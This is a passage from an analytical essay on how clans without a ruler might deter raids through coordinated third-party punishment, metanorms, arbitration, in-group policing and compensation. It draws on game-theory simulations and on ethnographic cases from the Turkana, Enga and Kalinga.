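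Each punisher may also lose less as more of them take part. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, assume that each punisher's loss falls faster than the number of punishers rises. A lone punisher loses k, and each of m punishers loses k/mᵃ, with a = 2 in their main calculations. For the clans, a lone punisher would lose 1, each of two would lose 0.25, and each of three would lose about 0.11. δ would then have to exceed only 0.2 for C to join D.

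In their model, people who are willing to punish first signal this to the others, at some loss to themselves. They then punish only if enough others have signalled too, so that none has to act alone. Willing punishers do better than everyone else only in groups that have exactly the number required, because each of them is then indispensable. In groups of 18 unrelated people, where cooperation produces twice what cooperators give up, punishers can persist only if each waits for at least three others to signal, because with fewer they lose more by punishing than they gain.

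This logic suits a small number of clans, since messengers can find out whether C, D and E are all willing before anyone marches. But if all three are willing and two are enough, each would like to be the one that stays at home. It is also less certain that the burden on each punisher falls as more join. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles argue that it does because a heavily outnumbered target can hardly hurt the people punishing him, but this is less true when the target is a clan.

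C can also punish to influence how A treats C. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) simulates people who remember who has punished them and afterwards cooperate whenever that person is present. The simulated groups had 5 to 25 people, willingness to punish varied by degrees, and people could belong to several overlapping groups. Punishment and cooperation evolved readily because the punisher himself benefited from the better behaviour he enforced. This motive is too narrow to support a norm against raiding, because A may learn to leave C and C's friends alone but continue to raid B whenever C is far away.

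Punishment also influences people who were not punished, because it gives the punisher a reputation. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) describes a model of third-party punishment in which 1,000 individuals occupy positions in a network and interact only with their neighbours. Two neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma while an uninvolved individual watches and may give up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from either player. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Opportunists check their neighbours' record of punishing, then cooperate or defect depending on which gives them the higher payoff. Observers may punish defectors, cooperators, everyone or no one. After each round, individuals tend to copy neighbours who earned higher payoffs, and occasionally they try a random strategy.

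The simulations vary the strength of ties and mobility. The strength of ties is 1/d for an individual with d neighbours, since a person with few neighbours deals with each of them more often. Mobility is the probability that an individual swaps places with a random member of the population in a given generation. Over 5,000 generations, punishment of defectors became established only when ties were strong and mobility was low. Punishers who live close together make the opportunists around them cooperate, and they benefit from that cooperation themselves. When people move often, a punisher makes a sacrifice to reform neighbours who will soon be interacting with others instead.

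Five clans that all deal with one another have four neighbours each, so the strength of ties is ¼, the same value that De and colleagues used when they varied mobility. Farming villages seldom move and states cannot, but nomadic bands can move away from a quarrel, which also makes it easier for an attacker to escape the neighbours who would punish it. Conditions for third-party punishment therefore look favourable among settled groups, but the way it spreads in the model is less relevant to them. In a population of 1,000, a cluster of punishers can grow at the expense of those around it. Among five clans, there may be only one punisher at first, and a single lost battle could end third-party punishment there.

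### Specialists who police one another

Another possibility is to pay someone to punish. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, model a population of producers and enforcers. Each round has three steps.

1. Producers meet in pairs. Each can pay c to give the other b, or cheat by giving nothing.
2. An enforcer takes a share τ of what the two producers have, as a tax. He can then pay v to impose a loss of p on either of them.
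3. Enforcers meet in pairs, and each may attack the other to seize his tax revenue. An enforcer whom another attacks suffers a loss of l.

Producers know nothing about one another's past, so they have no reason of their own to cooperate. Enforcers can pay f to learn what their clients did and which enforcers are in good standing. To stay in good standing, an enforcer must punish every client who cheated and no client who cooperated. He must also attack enforcers in bad standing and leave those in good standing alone. Any breach puts him in bad standing for several rounds. The system extends Kandori's labels to people who make their living by using force.

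Full cooperation can last if

p > (1 − τ)c and l > 2 × max(f, v).

The first condition makes cheating unprofitable for producers. The second makes an attack by another enforcer harmful enough to keep enforcers honest. Rounds must also be likely to continue, and bad standing must last long enough. In a simplified version of the model, the population moves towards cooperation once the share of honest enforcers exceeds f/l, which is only 6% with Mohlin and colleagues' baseline values of f = 0.3 and l = 5. They also simulated a less favourable case, in which cooperation brings smaller benefits and cooperation, information and punishment all cost more. Cheats and predatory enforcers came to dominate in that case, even though both inequalities still hold.

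Enforcers strong enough to punish cheats are also strong enough to rob the producers they serve. The model always has an equilibrium in which enforcers collect taxes from producers, ignore cheating and attack one another. A subtler danger is the "parochial" enforcer, who keeps the peace with other enforcers in good standing but does nothing for producers. If only parochial and predatory enforcers are available, the parochial ones prevail and producers cheat. In the baseline simulation, where honest enforcers compete with both, honest enforcers are the most common kind and most producers cooperate.

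The Sicilian mafia is Mohlin and colleagues' main example. A cattle breeder in Palermo told the sociologist Diego Gambetta that he and his butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man a percentage to enforce the deal. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a commission of mafia families regulated violence, required permission for killings and punished members who broke the rules. It did not prevent wars between the families from 1961 to 1963 and from 1981 to 1985.

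The mafia families are groups with their own force and no ruler above them, so this model can work with a small number of players. It fits a region of clans less well because producers in the model cannot strike back, whereas each clan can fight and does its own farming or fishing. If C alone specialised in protection, no other enforcer could discipline it. B would pay C anything up to 5 to avoid a raid, whether C was protecting it from A or threatening to carry out the raid itself. The region would need at least two protectors of similar strength, and they would have to care about more than peace between themselves.

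### Why punishment can also sustain raiding

The motives described so far could make clans punish almost anything. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, reached this conclusion with a model of individuals. They began with people who punish free riders and thereby make them cooperate. According to Krasnow and colleagues' summary, punishment dies out if it harms the punisher more than it benefits him in the long run. If it benefits him more, punishers survive alongside free riders and people who cooperate without punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why people punish defectors*, add that punishers then remain a modest share of the population, because others can enjoy the benefits without punishing.

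Boyd and Richerson then considered people who punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them. Once such people are common, anyone who breaks the rule or doesn't enforce it does worse than those who comply. The argument does not depend on what the rule requires, so punishment can stabilise a harmful practice as easily as a useful one.

Suppose the clans in the five-clan example instead expect everyone to join A's raid on an outside village, and withdraw protection for a year from any clan that refuses. Joining loses a clan 1 now, and refusing loses it an expected 4 next year, so a clan does better by joining if δ is above ¼. This is the same condition under which clans would punish A for raiding. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, too, the condition for stability does not depend on how much good the contribution does. The Turkana men who beat a deserter from a raiding party are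 also enforcing a norm, one that supports raids.

Something other than enforcement must therefore explain why the rule should be peace. One proposal is that societies with useful rules outcompete the rest. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) simulates many groups that contain free riders, people who cooperate but do not punish, and people who do both. Within a group, people tend to copy whoever is doing well, which works against punishers, but groups with more cooperation tend to win conflicts and replace the losers. According to *Model 11*, a tutorial that recreates the simulation, the losers need not die, since they can disband and join the winning group.

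Because of migration, competition between groups is usually too weak to preserve a habit of helping that leaves the helper worse off. Punishment is easier to preserve because a punisher loses something extra only when someone offends, while a cooperator loses something every time they cooperate. If punishing a raid sets a clan back by 1 unit and raids happen every second year, the clan falls behind one that does not punish by an average of 0.5 units a year. If a raid happens only once in 50 years, it falls behind by 0.02 units a year. A small advantage for societies that contain punishers can outweigh such a small loss. The loss never quite disappears, because there are always some offences, if only by accident.

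This explanation is weakest when the actors are a small number of groups. It can account for punishment inside a clan, since there have been many clans and some have replaced others. For it to explain why clans punish one another's raids, whole regions, each with several clans, would have to compete, and peaceful regions would have to displace violent ones repeatedly. Today's states form a single worldwide system with no rival to displace it. Competition by war could also favour regions whose clans keep peace with one another but raid other regions.

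The theory is disputed even for individuals. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people punish every breach of a norm regardless of what the norm is. He thinks people judge norms by their own interests and reshape them where they can, which often benefits the group because its members depend on its success. Krasnow and colleagues also question whether people punish those who cooperate but do not punish others.

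If Smith is right, a few clans could choose peace without any competition between regions, but only if enough of them wanted it. In a raid, the attacker gains 3 and the victim loses 5. A clan that cares only about its own results will therefore favour a ban on raiding if it expects to be the victim in more than three-eighths of the raids it is involved in. Most clans of ordinary strength would expect this, but a clan so strong that its neighbours rarely dare to attack it would not, and the others would also lose the most by punishing that clan.

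## Punishing those who fail to punish

A clan that loses its standing for ignoring a raid becomes an easy target, but the other clans don't have to use any resources to punish it. They could also penalise it directly, much as they penalise the raiders. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this kind of rule, called a metanorm, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his computer model it prevented nearly all offences, but researchers who later rebuilt the model found that this success was often temporary.

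### The norms game

Axelrod began with a game that had no metanorm. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo 2005) describes it as having 20 players, each with two traits that range from 0 to 1 and start at random values. Boldness is a player's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that he punishes an offender he has seen.

1. A player gets an opportunity to break the norm and learns the chance, S, that any given player will see him do it. S can be anything from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. He breaks the norm if his boldness is greater than S. He then gains 3, and each of the other 19 players loses 1.
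2. Each player who sees the offence can punish it. The offender loses 9 each time, and the punisher loses 2.
3. After every player has had four opportunities, a new generation replaces the old one. Players who did much better than average leave two copies of themselves, those who did much worse leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional copying errors change the traits.

Suppose a player with a boldness of 4/7 gets an opportunity where S is 0.3. He breaks the norm, and on average 5.7 of the other 19 players see him. If their vengefulness is 2/7, about 1.6 of them punish him, so he loses nearly 15 after gaining 3. Bold players therefore do badly at first. But each punisher also loses 2, and players who see the offence and do nothing avoid that loss, so vengefulness declines. Once it falls below about 6%, a player gains on average by breaking the norm at this value of S.

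Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with very bold players who hardly ever punished, and the other three ended with players who had little boldness and varying vengefulness. He concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Adding the metanorm

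In the second version of the game, a player who sees an offence and does not punish it can be punished too. Each of the other 18 players notices this failure with the same probability S. Anyone who punishes him for it loses 2 and makes him lose 9. Axelrod again ran the game five times for 100 generations, and the norm became established every time. He concluded that such metanorms can prevent offences if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

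Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in force after 100 generations in almost all of their 1,000 runs, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued. Their analysis shows that the game has two stable states. In one, everybody breaks the norm and nobody punishes. In the other, everybody is fully vengeful and breaks the norm only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

The norm is fragile even when people keep it, because the few remaining offences are hard to see. If everyone is fully vengeful, a player who ignores an offence expects to lose 18 × 9 × S = 162S, while one who punishes it loses 2. Punishing is therefore better only if S is above 2/162, or about 1.2%. If players become slightly less bold than in the stable state, most offences are so well hidden that a witness can safely ignore them. Vengefulness then starts to fall, which makes ignoring offences even safer.

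Vengefulness can also fall by chance, because vengeful and forgiving players do equally well as long as nobody breaks the norm. By the time somebody breaks it again, too few players may be willing to punish him.

Galan and Izquierdo then varied the game to see how far the result depended on Axelrod's choices.

| Change to Axelrod's metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| None, but up to a million generations | Usually collapsed in the end |
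| Copying errors one-tenth as frequent | Collapsed much sooner and seldom recovered |
| Punishing a shirker costs 0.2 and takes 0.9 from him | Collapsed quickly |
| Breaking the norm gains 10 instead of 3 | Held in almost all runs |
| Pairs of players drawn at random, with the better one copied | Collapsed quickly, and almost always in the long run |

Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge that few societies keep the same structure long enough for results over a million generations to matter. But some of the changes led to a quick collapse, so the criticism doesn't rest only on very long runs. Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In one round, a player could gain 3 by breaking the norm, lose up to 171 as punishment, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. By contrast, people who complain about a colleague for being late rarely complain as much about those who said nothing to him.

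The norm lasted longer when breaking it was more tempting, because more offences made it more likely that players who ignored them would be caught. A norm against killing between groups may produce too few offences for this to happen. If it works well, decades can pass without a raid, and nobody learns which clans are no longer willing to punish one. This is less of a problem for clans than for Axelrod's players, who cannot talk, because clan leaders can renew a promise to punish even when there is nothing to punish.

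### Punishing offenders but not shirkers

Axelrod gave each player a single number for vengefulness, so anyone willing to punish offenders was equally willing to punish shirkers, the players who let offenders go unpunished. He thought the metanorm of punishing shirkers needed this link. Without it, players could first stop punishing shirkers and then, once shirking was safe, stop punishing offenders too.

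Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, objects that the link builds the result into the model. Nobody suffers for failing to punish shirkers, and punishing them leaves the punisher worse off, so willingness to do it should disappear unless the model's rules preserve it. When he made this willingness a separate trait in large populations where everyone was in contact with everyone else, it fell to zero in every simulation. Random changes still occasionally produced a player who punished shirkers, and in his model one such player could punish the whole population, so some threat remained.

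Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, got a different result with 20 players. They ran the game 100 times for 1,000 generations each, and the norm held just as well when willingness to punish offenders and willingness to punish shirkers were separate traits. The second settled about 40% below the first.

The disagreement may arise because Sobkowicz's players lose payoff for being vigilant even when there is nobody to punish, while Prietula and Conway's lose it only when they punish someone. If hardly anyone shirks, being ready to punish shirkers barely lowers the payoff of Prietula and Conway's players. But Prietula and Conway's runs were a thousandth as long as Galan and Izquierdo's longest, so they don't show that the norm would have lasted. Galan and Izquierdo think it unlikely to last without the link.

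Prietula and Conway also rebuilt Axelrod's two-group version, which is closer to the problem of raiding. The strong group has 20 members and the weak group has 10. An offence harms only members of the other group, and only they can punish it. Members of the strong group take 9 from an offender, and members of the weak group take 3. Each group punishes its own members who fail to punish offenders.

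Without a metanorm, both groups offended freely. With a metanorm and a single vengefulness trait, offences fell but remained common, especially among the strong. When vengefulness was split into separate traits, the weak group's average boldness fell to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 7, but the strong group offended as much as before. The metanorm helped the strong protect themselves from the weak but did not protect the weak. There was no third group to punish the strong, and the result suggests why one would be needed.

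### Who can see whom

Everyone in Axelrod's game can watch everyone else. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011) placed 50 players in networks where they could observe and punish only their own contacts, though an offence still harmed the whole population. To punish someone for failing to punish an offender, a player had to be in contact with both of them, so the metanorm could operate only where three players were all in contact with one another.

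Galán and colleagues tested 6,000 networks in simulations of 50,000 generations each. The norm held more of the time in networks with more triangles (three players all connected to each other). For a given number of triangles, it held less of the time when players had more contacts. Extra contacts give a player more offenders to punish, and punishing them lowers his own score. Without triangles, nobody can see whether he fails to punish. In three example networks, the norm was in collapse 95%, 50% and 5% of the time.

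According to *Establishing norms with metanorms over interaction topologies*, metanorms fail to establish a norm in networks where a few players, called hubs, have far more contacts than the rest. They can establish one in regular grids and in "small worlds", where most contacts are local but a few reach far away.

In Sobkowicz's simulations of 2,000 players with roughly 5 to 20 contacts each, pockets of offenders survived even when the penalty was well above the gain, because some players had few vigilant neighbours. Offending became profitable in more cases when two or three neighbours had to act together to punish someone. Clans face the same requirement, since it takes two punishers to make A's raid unprofitable.

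Five clans that all deal with one another form ten triangles, and other clans witness any failure to punish. If the clans live around a lake and each deals only with the clan on either side, there are no triangles. Suppose they live in the order A, B, C, D, E, with E next to A. Apart from A, E deals only with D, which has no contact with A. If E ignores A's raid on B, D might never learn that there was a raid for E to punish.

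### The regress among five clans

Suppose all five clans do know that A has raided B. C is ready to punish A, but D would save 1 by staying at home. Now suppose a rule lets any clan give up 1 to make a shirker lose 2. If C is certain to enforce this rule, D loses 2 by staying at home and only 1 by punishing A, so D does better by joining in, and so does E. C's threat has brought in the other two, and A ends up with 3 − 6 = −3. If A expects this, it does not raid, and no clan loses anything.

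But C may not carry out its threat. If D stays at home anyway, C ends up with −2 if it punishes both A and D, but −1 if it punishes only A. D and E can each work this out and decide to stay at home. That leaves C to face A alone, and since A still gains 1 from a raid that only one clan punishes, C has little reason to act either.

A further rule could require E to punish C for letting D off. But E would have to give up 1 to do this, so it too would need to fear punishment for refusing. With only five clans, the punishers soon run out. If A raids B, D fails to punish A, C fails to punish D, and E fails to punish C, only B, the victim of the raid, is left to punish E.

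Prietula and Conway report several versions of this objection. Henrich and Boyd complain that a metanorm only pushes the problem to a higher order, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom found the reasoning circular. The social theorist Jon Elster doubted that people often punish those who fail to punish.

One reply is to replace the endless series of rules with a single rule: punish anyone who has broken this rule, including anyone who did not punish when he should have. Boyd and Richerson's punishers of non-punishers follow a rule like this. If E expects to lose 2 next year for letting C off now, giving up 1 to punish C is worthwhile when δ, the weight E gives to next year, is above one half. The same calculation applies to whichever clan has to punish E, so the clans police one another and no final enforcer is needed.

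This works only as long as the clans expect it to work. If E thinks that nobody will punish it for doing nothing, it does better by doing nothing, so a general belief that nobody will punish is also self-fulfilling. Axelrod's game has two stable states for much the same reason. Clans could escape the state in which nobody punishes by publicly agreeing to punish, but each would still have to believe that the others meant it.

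Henrich and Boyd argue that punishment may be easier to sustain at higher levels because it is needed less often. Suppose there is one raid a year, some clan fails to punish it one time in ten, and some other clan lets that failure pass one time in ten. A clan that punishes every offence then punishes raiders once a year on average, clans that fail to punish raiders once every ten years, and clans that let those failures pass once every hundred years. Since the higher levels require so little extra punishment, even a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough to sustain it. This argument suits large populations better than a group of five clans, where there may be no clear majority to copy.

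Clans could also pay the punisher. Sobkowicz replaced the metanorm with a bounty, so that those who caught an offender shared part of his fine. If C could keep all of the 2 it took from D, it would gain 1 by punishing D, and no one would need to threaten C to make it act. But in his simulations, larger bounties increased both punishment and offending, because players did best by offending and punishing others at the same time. A bounty for attacking shirkers would similarly give a clan a reason to raid its neighbours and claim afterwards that they had shirked.

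Refusing to deal with shirkers avoids this danger. Prietula and Conway quote an example from the sociologist James Coleman about bankers in London's financial district. A banker there must not do business with anyone who has broken the code of ethics, or with anyone who still does business with such a person. (States do the same when they impose secondary sanctions.) Coleman thought the rule was hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had very similar interests. The rule can also leave those who follow it with few trading partners. Among five clans, if D and E keep trading with the offender, A, then C must stop trading with all three and can trade only with B.

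### What the Turkana expect of punishers

Simulations can't resolve Elster's doubt, which is about what people actually do. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, looked for metanorms among the Turkana, a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya. Turkana men raid neighbouring ethnic groups for cattle in parties of a few hundred, and each man has about a 1% risk of dying. No central authority makes them fight. Age-mates, men born within four to seven years of one another, beat deserters and cowards and may also fine them.

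Mathew told Turkana adults stories about an invented warrior who saw another man act as a coward on a raid. In some versions the warrior punished the coward appropriately, and in others he did nothing. Seventy people judged these versions. Another 60 judged a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. Fifty-nine people judged a man who either acted against adultery or let it pass, and 38 judged a warrior who retaliated against those who had punished him for cowardice. Mathew asked, among other things, whether the man they were judging had done wrong and whether people would criticise him, punish him, or refuse to help him.

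| Whose conduct drew more disapproval | Compared with | t | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior who ignored cowardice | One who punished it appropriately | 24.9 | 1.1 |
| Warrior who punished too harshly | One who punished appropriately | 34.2 | 2.3 |
| Warrior who punished an innocent man | One who punished appropriately | 42.2 | 2.8 |
| Warrior who punished too harshly | One who ignored cowardice | 4.6 | 0.3 |
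| Warrior who punished an innocent man | One who ignored cowardice | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Man who let adultery pass | One who acted against it appropriately | 31.8 | 1.6 |
| Warrior who retaliated against deserved punishment | One who retaliated against undeserved punishment | 14.7 | 0.9 |

The last column gives effect sizes roughly converted from Mathew's t-values. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All the differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The tests seem to treat each person's answers to seven questions as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are, but most of the differences are too large for this to change the conclusion.

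The Turkana in the study blamed people who failed to punish, but they blamed those who punished too harshly or punished the wrong man somewhat more. Mathew notes that this compares an act of violence with inaction. They were more tolerant of a man who hit back at his punishers if he had done nothing to deserve punishment.

People were also more likely to call a punishment wrong if one man carried it out without consulting others, or if the punishers came from outside the group that custom made responsible. That group is the coward's age-mates in cases of cowardice and the wronged man's clan in cases of adultery. Punishing as a group is also safer, but safety alone would not explain why people condemned a man who punished by himself. Mathew concludes that collective agreement makes the punishment legitimate.

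These results differ from those of many laboratory experiments, in which people often punish the punishers instead of the free riders. Mathew suggests that informal metanorms may decay in societies where courts and police do the punishing. Among the Turkana, however, nobody reported a real case in which the community directly punished a man for failing to punish. Such failures may be rare or hard to prove, or people may respond more mildly, for instance by withholding help. The Turkana experiments show what people say they would do, so they only partly answer Elster.

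All of this happens within one ethnic group, and the metanorm about cowardice helps the Turkana raid others. The Turkana case is therefore weak evidence that a metanorm could stop raids between groups, where the conditions that make punishment legitimate for the Turkana are usually missing. If C attacks A for raiding B, no custom makes C responsible for disciplining A. A's people will probably see the attack as punishment by an outsider acting alone, which Mathew's respondents tended to condemn. The clans could agree in advance that C, D and E will decide and act together, but they would still have to be sure that A was the raider, since the respondents disapproved most strongly of a man who punished the innocent.

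## Identifying the attackers and ending feuds

Suppose clan B finds two of its fishermen dead on the shore and blames clan A. A might deny the killings and blame strangers. Or it might admit them but claim that B killed one of A's people the winter before, which would make A the punisher and B the original offender. Clans C, D and E may all be willing to punish the guilty clan but not know which one it is, because an ambush leaves few witnesses and each side in an old feud can name an earlier death of its own.

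If the three clans wait until they are certain who the raiders were, most raids will go unpunished. But if they act on suspicion, they will sometimes attack a clan that did nothing and give it a real grievance against them.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

Suppose A comes under suspicion every year, whether or not it has raided anyone. C, D and E then either punish it together, which makes it lose 6, or leave it alone. Let q be the probability that they punish A if it did raid, and r the probability that they punish it if it did not. A can expect 3 − 6q if it raids and −6r if it stays at home. Staying at home is better only if

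6(q − r) > 3,

so q has to exceed r by more than one half.

If there are good witnesses, q might be 0.9 and r only 0.1. A then expects −2.4 from raiding and −0.6 from staying at home, so it stays at home. Suppose instead that raiders come at night and every clan on the lake uses the same boats and arrows. If the three clans remain just as quick to punish, q might still be 0.9, but r could rise to 0.45. A then expects −2.4 if it raids and −2.7 if it doesn't, so it does slightly better by raiding, even though the others punish nine in ten of its raids.

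They could do better by demanding more evidence. If that lowered q to 0.6 and r to 0.05, then 6(q − r) would be 3.3, which is just enough to deter A. Accuracy matters even more when fewer clans take part. With two punishers the condition is 4(q − r) > 3, so q must exceed r by more than 0.75.

When nobody can tell who began the fighting, the bystanders might punish both sides. That would deter A, but B would lose 5 in the raid and another 6 in the punishment, so B would have a strong reason to keep the raid secret.

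### Fear of a spiral, and in-group policing

Outsiders may not need to identify the culprit if his own group will punish him. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin analysed this possibility in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) to explain why neighbours from different ethnic groups usually live in peace even though individuals often quarrel.

In their model, people from two groups meet in random pairs, within or across groups, and play a prisoner's dilemma. They know how members of their own group have behaved but can't tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by an outsider therefore knows the culprit's group but not which member it was, and can't avoid that person in future.

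Fearon and Laitin find two main ways cooperation between the groups can last. In a spiral equilibrium, one offence leads the victim's group to stop cooperating with everyone in the culprit's group, which responds in kind. People behave well because they expect an offence to cause this breakdown. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's own group to find and punish him.

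The two threats differ greatly in how much harm they do when someone offends. Suppose two clans of 50 people trade with each other, the trade is worth 1 a year to each person, and a thief can gain 3. If a theft ends all trade for ten years, all 100 people, including the thief, lose 10 each, for a total of 1,000. If the thief's own clan instead shuts him out of benefits worth 1 a year for ten years, he still loses 10, but nobody else loses anything. Both threats deter him equally well, and neither does any harm as long as nobody steals.

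Mistakes also do less damage under in-group policing, because a misunderstanding harms only the person who caused it. Without such policing, if clans trade for an average of twenty years before a misunderstanding interrupts trade for ten, they lose a third of their trade.

A spiral has the advantage of requiring very little information, since B only has to know that the thief came from A. In-group policing requires A to know which of its members was the thief, and B has to trust A to punish him, although B may never see the punishment. If B loses that trust, a threat against the whole of A may be the only one it has left. That threat is weak where the two clans have little contact, since neither would lose much trade.

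Groups also find it harder to police their own members after a killing than after a theft. A clan can simply shun a thief, but a killer's relatives may have to hand him over or pay compensation for the death.

### Collective liability

Members of a group might stop their own raiders because of collective liability, among other reasons. This means that outsiders hold any or all members of the group answerable for what one member did. Suppose three bystanders punish all of clan A, which loses 6 as a result. Raiders who make up a tenth of the clan bear only 0.6 of that loss and can still profit, while the other members bear 5.4 and gain nothing. The other members would do better to stop the raiders themselves if they lost less than 5.4 by doing so.

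That gives the people best placed to know about a raid a reason to prevent it. It doesn't help if they find out too late, which is why the raiders Glowacki describes hid their plans. It also doesn't help if the elders who would bear much of the loss can't control the young men.

When the penalty is death, collective liability can also keep a feud going. If B avenges its fishermen by killing a random man from A, his brothers will see his death as a murder rather than a punishment. They may then kill someone from B on the same principle.

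Retaliation against a random member of the attackers' group can even make joining a raid more attractive. If A has 50 men and B will kill one of them at random after a raid, each man faces a 2% risk whether or not he took part, but those who took part get a share of the loot.

Payment avoids some of these problems. If clan A has to give clan B cattle or pigs, everyone in A still has a reason to restrain its young men, but there is no new death to avenge. The clans need some way to agree on who owes what.

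### Arbitration when both sides think they are right

Some quarrels begin without either side intending an offence. One clan may believe it has paid an old debt, while the other believes it has not. If the creditors retaliate, the debtors will see the attack as unprovoked and retaliate in turn.

Boyd and Mathew (2021) model this problem in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*. Two people interact repeatedly, and in each round each can give up c to provide the other with b. With probability e, someone who means to help fails but believes he helped. His partner sees what he actually did. They propose a solution called arbitration tit-for-tat, which has the following rules.

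1. Everyone starts in good standing. A player helps if his partner is in good standing or if he himself is in bad standing. Otherwise he refuses.
2. A player who thinks that his partner broke the rules by refusing to help asks a third party to decide. The third party is right with probability a.
3. If the third party finds that the partner broke the rules, the partner falls into bad standing. If not, the accuser does.
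4. In the next round, the player in bad standing helps while the other refuses. Both are then in good standing again.

Suppose a fisherman wrongly believes that he delivered his neighbour's share of the catch, and the neighbour complains. If the third party rules correctly, the fisherman has to help once without getting help in return. If the third party mistakenly believes the fisherman, the neighbour has to do so instead. Either ruling ends the quarrel and restores cooperation, because both men now know whose turn it is to give way. But a mistaken ruling works only if the neighbour accepts it despite knowing that it is wrong.

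Accuracy still matters, because otherwise nobody would complain. An accuser who wins saves c in the next round, and one who loses forgoes b. When errors are rare, complaining is therefore worthwhile only if ac > (1 − a)b, which means that

a > b/(b + c).

If help is worth three times what the helper gives up, the third party has to be right more than 75% of the time. When errors are common, deliberate cheating becomes the greater danger, and the third party must be about 80% accurate to prevent it. With 90% accuracy, the system can withstand deliberate cheating even if half of all attempts to help fail. Tossing a coin would give both players a clear ruling, but it would not deter cheats, because the ruling would not depend on what they did.

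Fees can discourage complaints too. If the accuser pays a tenth of c for each complaint, the fee makes little difference. If the accuser pays half of c, people will do better by letting offences pass unless the third party is right nearly 90% of the time.

Boyd and Mathew tested their rule against many alternatives but could not rule out that a more complex strategy would displace it. In a population where everyone always refuses to help, the rule spreads only once enough people follow it, and less accurate rulings raise the number needed.

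Their third parties are members of a community who already know what the others have been doing. The Ju/'hoansi foragers of Botswana, for example, settle disputes over food sharing by talking as a group until they agree. Clans around a lake may know much less about what happened on the far shore, and an arbitrator from C may have his own reasons for favouring A. The remedy, one round of unreturned help, is also mild. It may settle a dispute over fish, but it is unlikely to satisfy people whose brother has been killed.

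*Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common* (Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on people. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors, in which one partner moved before the other and they could use third-party arbitration. The predictions were that accurate arbitration would reduce misunderstandings and that even inaccurate arbitration would help a pair agree on what to do next.

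The players with the highest average payoffs used arbitration and were also forgiving. Together, these habits reduced the damage from errors and led to more cooperation. Forgiveness plays a larger role here than in Boyd and Mathew's rule, which requires a player to refuse help once after a ruling in his favour. The result is encouraging for disputes between partners who both want to continue their relationship, but it is weaker evidence about killing, where the stakes are far higher and someone may gain by pretending that an attack was a misunderstanding.

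### Compensation among the Enga

About 110 Enga tribes in highland Papua New Guinea fought with bows and arrows until 1990, when young men and hired fighters known as "Rambos" began to use shotguns and semi-automatic rifles (University of Utah, 2012). The wars killed 4,816 people between 1990 and 2010. That was about 1% of the Enga, according to Culotta (2012), in *Turning from war to peace in Papua New Guinea*.

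In *Toward peace* (2012), the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the Enga lawyer Nitze Pupu studied how the fighting subsided. They gathered data on 501 recent wars, 129 customary court sessions, and warfare before colonial rule. There were roughly 500 wars in two decades, and the average war killed about ten people. Youths aged about 17 to 28 had taken control of the fighting, and after some 15 years of devastation people asked older leaders to adapt the customary ways of making peace. The numbers of wars and deaths then fell steeply.

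The Enga ended wars mainly through village courts, which meet outdoors and have the state's approval. These courts had previously dealt with local disputes. The journalist Bruce Bower describes how they came to settle many wars by deciding how much communities owed one another, usually in pigs, for killings and other offences. Culotta dates the change to around 2005, when the Enga began taking to court offences that might once have started a war, and by 2011 few of them were fighting.

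Compensation of this kind makes identification easier. If each clan pays for the people it killed, the court has to establish how many died and which clan killed them, but not who fired each shot or who started the war. Since the whole clan contributes, its members also have a reason to restrain their young men.

It is less clear how much of the decline the courts caused. Wiessner and Pupu conducted more than 300 interviews, and the first explanation in a summary by the IIRP, an institute for restorative practices, is that people were tired of war. Exhausted clans might have stopped fighting anyway, though without the courts they would have found it harder to agree on terms. The courts may do less to restrain a clan that still expects to profit from war. The peace also did not hold everywhere. In February 2024, an ambush during tribal fighting in Enga Province killed dozens of men.

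Calculations of gain and loss also explain only part of what the peacemakers did. Wiessner (2019) describes in *Collective Action for War and for Peace* how leaders had to win over individuals with different aims, and combined practical arguments with emotional appeals and ritual. Glowacki quotes her observation that the Enga language has no word for peace.

### Kalinga peace pacts

The Kalinga of northern Luzon, in the Philippines, made particular people responsible for keeping the peace. The Kalinga also had a strong tradition of raiding. Glowacki quotes the anthropologist Edward Dozier, whose elderly informants remembered enjoying the excitement of preparing for a raid.

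In a Kalinga peace pact, or *bodong*, each of the two communities has a pact-holder who answers for his side's offences. If someone from his community kills or robs a person from the other, the victim's people take their complaint to him instead of looking for someone to kill. He has to find the culprit and obtain compensation from the culprit's family. Under the older custom, he himself might have to take revenge on the culprit.

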